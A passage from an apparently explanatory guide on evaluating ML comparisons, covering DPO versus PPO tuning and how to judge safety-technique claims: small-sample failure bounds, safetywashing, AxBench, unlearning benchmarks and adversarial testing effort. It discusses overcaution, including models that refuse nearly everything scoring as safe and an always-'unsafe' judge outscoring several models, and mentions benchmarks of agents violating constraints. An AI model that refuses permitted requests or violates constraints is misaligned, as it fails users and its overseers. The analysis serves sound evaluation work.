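A score of 1 doesn't measure how many benchmark points the bad choice lost. Mahadik and colleagues also trained each combination with only one seed, so luck may have affected some rankings, and several of the best values lay at the edge of the grid. The overall pattern is still a serious problem for studies that use one set of DPO settings throughout, as Li did for models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

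The best learning rate also depends on the kind of test. At 4 billion parameters, a rate of 0.0000004 worked best on tests of chat quality, while one five times as high worked best on tests with fixed answers. A researcher who tunes DPO for conversation and then compares it with PPO on mathematics may therefore put DPO at a disadvantage. Validation loss was a poor substitute for either kind of test, since the combination of settings with the lowest loss performed on average about halfway between the best and the worst, or slightly below.

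Proper tuning does not require training every combination to the end. After about 30% of training, the ranking of the combinations already correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size. A team could start many runs for each method and finish only the promising ones.

### Why the studies disagree and what survives

PPO's best-supported advantage over DPO is in programming. PPO beat DPO on programming in both 2024 studies, which used different models and data, and Ivison and colleagues found the advantage on all five of their datasets. The size of the advantage is uncertain because neither study tuned DPO as thoroughly as PPO or gave the two methods equal computation. The evidence that PPO improves general quality more than DPO is much weaker, since its lead of 0.7 points is small compared with how much DPO's score can change with different settings.

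Some of PPO's lead over DPO probably comes from training on answers the model generates during training, rather than from the algorithm itself. In the dialogue experiment by Xu and colleagues, a separate reward model gave DPO an average score of 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718, so generating new answers closed more than 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. This would also explain why DPO did so well in the study by Spangher and colleagues, where it also learned from new answers. In Li's experiments at 1.5 billion parameters, a form of GRPO scored 58.0% against 49.1% for ordinary DPO, but it used more than eight times as much GPU time. New answers can't be the whole explanation, because iterative DPO did worse than SFT alone on programming problems.

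Spangher and colleagues found that simpler algorithms can beat PPO. They cite an earlier paper, *Back to Basics* (2024), which found that REINFORCE and a variant of it beat PPO under certain conditions, but they call its search for settings somewhat limited. Their own search left out some of PPO's important settings and used only a 2-billion-parameter model. The claim needs to be tested against a more thoroughly tuned PPO before anyone relies on it.

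No variant of DPO has reliably beaten a well-tuned version of the original. Some may still be 2 or 3 points better, since the experiments could easily miss gains of that size. There is better evidence that pairwise losses outperform pointwise ones, at least for models of about 7 billion parameters or more on tasks of medium difficulty. The advantage appeared on three model families after separate tuning, and again when the researchers changed nothing about the loss except whether it was pairwise or pointwise.

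## Judge claims that one safety technique is better

Safety techniques are meant to stop a model from doing harm, for example by training it to refuse dangerous requests or by removing dangerous knowledge. Their scores often count failures, so the best possible score is zero. A low score can come from a good technique, but also from a weak model, a model that refuses almost everything, or an easy test.

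### What zero failures can show

Suppose 20 techniques each fail on 2% of harmful prompts, and a benchmark tests each one on 200 such prompts. Each technique has a 1.8% chance (0.98²⁰⁰) of showing no failures. There is about a 30% chance that at least one of the 20 will show no failures and top the leaderboard with a perfect score.

The usual formula for the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives zero when the observed failure rate p is zero, so the perfect score would have no error bar at all. It is better to find the failure rate that would leave only a 5% chance of seeing no failures in n prompts:

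*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

For small p, the solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 200 prompts, it gives a 95% upper bound of 1.5%, which excludes the true rate of 2%.

The rule works for a technique chosen before the test. Here the reader picked the technique because it had no failures, so the winner's curse applies. A Bonferroni correction for 20 techniques replaces 0.05 with 0.0025, whose natural logarithm is about −6. The bound then becomes 6/n, or 3%, and includes the true rate.

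A retest of the winner on fresh prompts needs no such correction. On 200 new prompts, this winner would fail about four times on average and have a 98% chance of failing at least once. The table shows roughly how many prompts a retest needs to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below a chosen limit.

| Failures in the retest | Limit of 1% | Limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
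| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 |

The team should fix the number of prompts in advance, because adding more until the technique passes would bring back the selection problem. A small retest can also reject a good technique. A technique with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 prompts without a failure. If the retest uses 775 prompts and allows up to three failures, the chance of passing rises to about 46%.

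Comparing two techniques takes even more data. To detect a difference between failure rates of 2% and 1% with 80% power, a team needs about 2,300 prompts per technique if the failures are unrelated. About 780 prompts are enough if both techniques are tested on the same prompts and the worse one fails on every prompt where the better one fails.

These figures assume that the prompts are independent. Suppose a set of 200 prompts contains only 20 different requests, each in ten wordings, and a technique always handles all ten wordings the same way. The set then has only 20 separate tests, and zero failures give an upper bound of about 14%. Even if the prompts are independent, an automatic grader that misses one harmful answer in five raises the bound from 1.5% to about 1.9%.

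### When a safety score measures capability

A more capable model may get a better safety score simply because it understands the questions. Capability is then a confounder, another cause of a difference that a reader might credit to the safety technique. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) measured how closely scores on existing safety benchmarks correlate with capability.

They first collected 26 chat models' scores on general tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They combined these into one capability score, using the weighted sum that varied most between models, which captured about 71% of the variation. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on that benchmark and their ranking by capability. A correlation of 1 means that the models rank in the same order on safety as on capability, and −1 means that the order is reversed.

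| Benchmark | What counts as safer | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
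| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68, so the benchmarks in the top four rows are about as closely tied to capability as another capability test would be. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined have this problem. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety gains.

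The negative correlations create the opposite problem. On WMDP, a model scores as safer when it answers fewer questions about dangerous subjects correctly, so a weak model can look safe because it knows little about anything.

Even a measure that works within one model can mislead across models. The Brier score, which people often use to assess whether a model's stated confidence is realistic, is the sum of two parts:

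*Brier score = calibration error + average of a(1 − a)*

Here a is the model's actual accuracy at each level of confidence, and lower scores are better. Suppose one model is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.24 and the second 0.09. Ren and colleagues found that, across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with only 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

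A correlation across different models doesn't prove that a particular technique works by raising capability. Researchers can apply two techniques to the same model and check that its general abilities stay the same. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to stop following norms like this once a benchmark becomes popular, as happened in research on image corruption. That is a good reason to design benchmarks that don't depend on capability, but it doesn't invalidate a study that followed the norm.

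The correlations are also uncertain. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.33 has a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.64, and the interval would be wider if related models counted for less. In a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post by adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), a reader called nostalgebraist asked what "slope" meant in the paper, which doesn't explain the term in its methods. The size of the effect matters as well as the correlation. If every model scored between 90 and 91 on a safety benchmark, their safety ranking could match their capability ranking perfectly even if extra capability barely changed safety.

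Later studies confirm that the choice of benchmark matters more than any general rule. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to act dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and Arena ratings. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared newer models from nine product families with their predecessors on the same 40 scenarios. Violation rates fell in five families and rose in four, including Grok (by 22.8 percentage points) and GPT (by 14.9).

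*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models. With seven models, doing well on one benchmark seemed to go with doing badly on another. The correlation was −0.64, which is not significant at the 5% level for so few models. With 18 models, it was 0.02. After adjusting for general knowledge, the study found no clear link between three of the safety scores and success on ordinary agent tasks.

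### Compare techniques at equal helpfulness

A model that refuses every request never helps anyone do harm. Most techniques have a setting that makes them stricter, which reduces harmful failures but blocks more harmless requests. This invented example shows two techniques at three levels of strictness.

| Harmless requests refused | Harmful failures with A | Harmful failures with B |
|---|---|---|
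| 2% | 8% | 5% |
| 5% | 5% | 3% |
| 20% | 1% | 1.5% |

B is safer when both techniques refuse 5% of harmless requests. A is better only for someone willing to refuse a fifth of them. But if A's developers publish the result from the bottom row and B's developers publish the one from the middle row, A seems three times as safe, with 1% failures against 3%.

The right balance depends on how common and how serious the harm is. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, so that a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones. At the published settings, A fails on 10 of these and B on 30, but A refuses about 150,000 more harmless requests than B. The extra refusals might be worthwhile if the failures could help someone build a weapon, but not if they only produced rude jokes.

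To match two techniques, a team can adjust each one on data separate from the test set until both refuse the same share of harmless requests, then compare their harmful failures on the test set. The harmless requests should include some that resemble harmful ones, such as ordinary questions about medicine or computer security. A filter that blocks certain words would wrongly refuse many of these, even if it rarely refused questions about the weather.

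Two models that refuse equally often may not be equally helpful, because a model can answer a request and still be vague or useless. The team should also compare the quality of the answers and the models' scores on ordinary tasks.

A single combined score can hide excessive caution. In the R-Judge benchmark, models judge whether an agent's behavior was safe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* reports that always answering "unsafe" would earn a score of 0.690, higher than 5 of the 21 models with valid results, even though all of those models could tell safe from unsafe cases to some extent. The benchmark uses F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe cases caught. If a fraction u of the cases are unsafe, always raising the alarm gives

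*F1 = 2u / (1 + u)*

An F1 score of 0.690 from flagging every case as unsafe implies that about 53% of the cases were unsafe. Publishing the false alarm rate next to F1 would expose the problem, because this strategy raises a false alarm on every safe case.

### AxBench and the case for simple baselines

Steering is an attempt to control a model by changing its internal activity as it writes. One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that breaks this activity into thousands of features, each ideally representing one concept. Strengthening a feature should push the model toward its concept.

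*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with simpler methods on two Gemma models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. It used 500 concepts for each of four model layers and tuned each method's settings separately. Methods that need training got up to 144 examples per concept. The steered model then had to follow ordinary instructions while working the concept into its answers.

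An AI judge rated each answer from 0 to 2 for use of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. If the concept is baseball, an answer that repeats "baseball" and ignores the question gets no credit. This matters because stronger steering made every method worse at following instructions.

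| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a form of fine-tuning | 0.741 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new steering method from the same paper | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.165 |

Simply asking the model to include the concept worked best. Among steering methods, SAEs did worse than difference in means, a very simple method that subtracts the model's average activity on examples without the concept from its average activity on examples with it.

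Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength for each concept from 14 options using five instructions, then measured performance on five others. Five instructions often won't identify the best strength, which lowers the steering scores. Prompting has no strength setting, so it avoids this loss, but the loss is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.894 against 0.165.

SAEs also did poorly at detecting concepts in text. Detection was scored as the chance that a method rates a random passage with the concept above one without it. SAEs scored 0.695, while a classifier that used only word counts scored 0.914. Choosing SAE features with labeled examples raised the detection score to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, to 0.157.

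Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labeling of the features partly caused the poor results. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by labeling features with topic tags from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They kept the 50 best matches between features and tags and chose a steering strength for each. On several topics, SAEs then scored about as well as LoRA had in the original study, though still below prompting.

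The rebuttal shows that the original test understated how well SAEs can perform with well-chosen features. It doesn't show that SAEs match LoRA in general, because Jørgensen and Hansen selected concepts that the SAE already represented well and took LoRA's scores from the original study, which used other concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, perhaps because their labels were simpler, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too.

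Neither study shows which method is the best safeguard. Mentioning a concept on request is very different from refusing to do harm when a user is trying hard to get around the refusal. Wu and colleagues list vulnerability to jailbreaks as a limitation of prompting and fine-tuning, and AxBench doesn't test jailbreak resistance. The lesson of AxBench for safety claims is that a new method should beat a carefully written prompt before anyone calls it an advance.

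### Unlearning methods that changed places

Unlearning is meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, such as private facts or information useful for making weapons, without damaging the rest. Most benchmarks use a forget set of questions, which the model should fail, and a retain set, which it should still answer correctly.

In *Position* (2024), Thaker, Hu and colleagues found that 82% of 72 unlearning papers from 2024 used this design. They then made harmless changes to two popular benchmarks. One of these, TOFU, contains questions about 200 fictional authors, and a method must make the model forget some of them. They put one question about a forgotten author and one about a retained author into the same prompt. One method refused both questions and another answered both, although each had done well on retained authors when the questions came separately.

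A modified version of WMDP kept the right answer to each multiple-choice question on material the model was meant to retain, but replaced one wrong answer with the name of a virus that appears often in the material to be forgotten. The original model generally did slightly better on the modified questions. After unlearning with RMU, a leading method, the same model's accuracy fell by about 28 points, nearly to the level of random guessing. RMU had apparently trained the model to break down whenever it saw a term related to the forgotten material.

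Thaker and colleagues also tested a filter on TOFU that blocks any exchange containing a forgotten author's name. It removed no knowledge from the model, yet it blocked 99.7% to 100% of forget questions and no retain questions. Another method, ECO, used a classifier that had learned to recognize WMDP questions partly from a heading added by the testing software. The heading often included "college" for retained subjects but not for dangerous ones. Without the heading, the classifier was right only 37% of the time, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

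Unlearning rankings also depend on what the final score includes. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on TOFU using a 1-billion-parameter model. One of them, GradDiff, trains the model to make answers it should forget less likely and answers it should retain more likely. The paper budgeted 27 tuning trials per method, but the settings it lists for GradDiff make only 20 combinations. The table gives results for three of the methods.

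| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Score with privacy | Score without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 (1st) | 0.49 (6th) |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 (2nd) | 0.53 (5th) |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 (8th) | 0.87 (1st) |

The privacy score measures how closely the model resembles one that never saw the forgotten data. GradDiff scores poorly because it suppresses the forgotten facts too strongly, and unusually strong suppression can itself reveal that the model once learned them.

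The ranking without privacy is suspect because six of the eight methods beat a model that never saw the data, which is the kind of model unlearning is supposed to produce. Such a model has a forgetting score of only 0.31 and a usefulness score of 0.99, which would give it a combined score of about 0.47. The ranking with privacy has a weakness too, because Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by forgetting and usefulness alone. Gentler settings might have given GradDiff a much better privacy score.

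In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined nine methods on models that process both images and text. They used 139 real concepts, including people, landmarks and fruits, and tested the models on new pictures and questions. RMU clearly beat KL Min when both used a learning rate of 0.00001, but KL Min won by a wide margin when both used 0.00005.

When each method was tuned separately, two of the oldest and simplest methods, GradDiff (under the name GADiff) and SCRUB, ranked highest. A newer method, MANU, had beaten GradDiff on an earlier benchmark but came fifth on one model and sixth on the other. None of the nine methods solved the problem. On the LLaVA model, GradDiff cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions about pictures of forgotten concepts from 75% to 4%, but it also cut accuracy for retained concepts from 72% to 48%.

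When the questions used only text, GradDiff's accuracy on forgotten concepts was exactly 0%. A model that had only lost the knowledge would sometimes guess correctly, so this one must have been avoiding the correct answers or no longer giving usable ones. Chew and colleagues ranked methods by retained accuracy minus forgotten accuracy, with no privacy score, so their ranking also rewards forgetting too much. This helps explain why GradDiff does so well in their study and so badly in the main ranking by Dorna and colleagues.

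The type of question can hide other failures. RMU reduced the Qwen model's accuracy on pictures of concepts it was meant to forget from 89% to 2%, but the model still answered 84% of text questions about the same concepts. It had kept the knowledge and lost only the link between the picture and the name. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) adds that multiple-choice tests can miss damage that appears when a model writes its own answers. It also found that the methods that best resisted relearning of the forgotten material were generally not the ones that best resisted further training on other subjects.

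### Unequal effort by testers

In most comparisons of training methods, extra effort raises a score. For a defense against deliberate attacks, extra effort by the testers lowers it. Attackers will use whatever works, so the defense's score is its worst result over all the attacks tried:

*measured robustness = lowest score over the attacks tried*

Testing a defense against another attack can only lower its published robustness score or leave it unchanged. The score is therefore an upper limit on the defense's true robustness against attacks of that kind, and light testing makes a defense look good.

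Suppose a defense scores 70% on average across attacks, with a standard deviation of 5 points between attacks. Adapting the formula for the expected best of n to the lowest score gives an average minimum of 67.2% over two attacks and 60.7% over 20. Two equally good defenses would then appear 6.5 points apart only because one team tried 20 attacks and the other tried two.

Counting the worst result for each item lowers the score further. If one attack defeats a defense on 10% of items and another defeats it on a different 10%, the defense scores 90% against each attack alone. But an attacker who can try both succeeds on 20% of the items, so the defense should score 80%.

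Image recognition researchers faced this problem early. Small changes to a picture, often invisible to people, can make a model misidentify it, and many researchers proposed defenses. Each team chose the attacks used to test its own defense, and stronger tests by others often showed that the defense was much weaker than reported. AutoAttack was designed to fix this by providing a fixed set of automated attacks that anyone could run the same way. *RobustBench* (2020) built a public leaderboard on it, so every defense listed there is tested against at least those attacks.

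Developers can adapt their defenses to a standard test, as they can to any fixed benchmark, and some defenses may fail only against an attack designed specifically for them. *RobustBench* discusses these adaptive attacks as well as standardized ones. A high leaderboard position is good evidence that a defense resists the standard attacks, but weaker evidence that it would resist a determined attacker.

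The leaderboard also doesn't show how much accuracy on unaltered images models lose in exchange for robustness. *VanillaBench* (2026) points out that RobustBench lists only robust models, and adds ordinary models for comparison. Recent robust models have come closer to ordinary ones in accuracy, but the gap is still substantial, especially on harder datasets. Someone choosing between two defenses needs to know this loss as well as how robust each one is.

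Researchers have likewise found that language model defenses that looked strong in their developers' evaluations can fail when others test them harder.

To compare two defenses fairly, the same testers should spend the same number of hours and the same amount of computation on each, with equal knowledge of how it works. They should also report the worst score after each stage of testing, as in this invented example:

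| Hours of testing | Defense C | Defense D |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 84% |
| 50 | 78% | 80% |
| 200 | 61% | 79% |

C looks better after 10 hours of testing, but D is far stronger after 200. C's score was still falling when testing stopped, so even 61% may be much too high. Developers have little reason to keep attacking their own defense once they have a good result, so outside testers should do at least part of the testing.

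### The cost of a wrong verdict

If a capability leaderboard ranks the wrong model first, most users get a slightly weaker model, and they can often notice its mistakes and switch. But an ineffective safeguard can seem to work for months because the failures it should prevent are rare. During that time, a developer that trusts it may remove older protections or release a more dangerous model.

The average failure rate can also understate the danger. People who want to cause harm look for prompts that work and share them, so a weakness that affects 1 random prompt in 1,000 may affect nearly every request from someone who knows about it. Failures also differ in severity. If technique E allows insults in 20 of 1,000 tests and technique F allows serious help with a weapon in two, F has the lower failure rate but is the worse safeguard.

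The burden of proof should therefore fall on those proposing the new technique. Suppose an existing safeguard fails twice in 1,000 tests and a proposed replacement fails three times. The difference is far from statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval includes an increase of about five failures per 1,000, which would more than triple the failure rate. Before replacing the safeguard, the team should decide how large an increase it could tolerate and test enough prompts to rule out a larger one.

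Wrongly rejecting a technique also does harm. For example, a team that abandoned SAEs after AxBench would have missed the better results that came from choosing features differently.

A team considering a new technique can start with the test that takes the least work, which is to compare it with a good prompt and a simple filter on the same model, at the same rate of refusing harmless requests. If the technique wins, the team should retest it on fresh prompts, choosing how many to use based on the highest failure rate the team could accept. Outside testers should then attack the new technique and the current safeguard with equal effort, and include ways of asking that the developers didn't train on.

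Good results at every stage don't settle how the technique will perform with real users. The team can limit the damage from a mistake by first adding the new technique to the old safeguard for a small group of users, and by checking a sample of conversations for failures that the automatic monitoring missed. It should remove the old safeguard only if the new technique meets the failure limit on its own.
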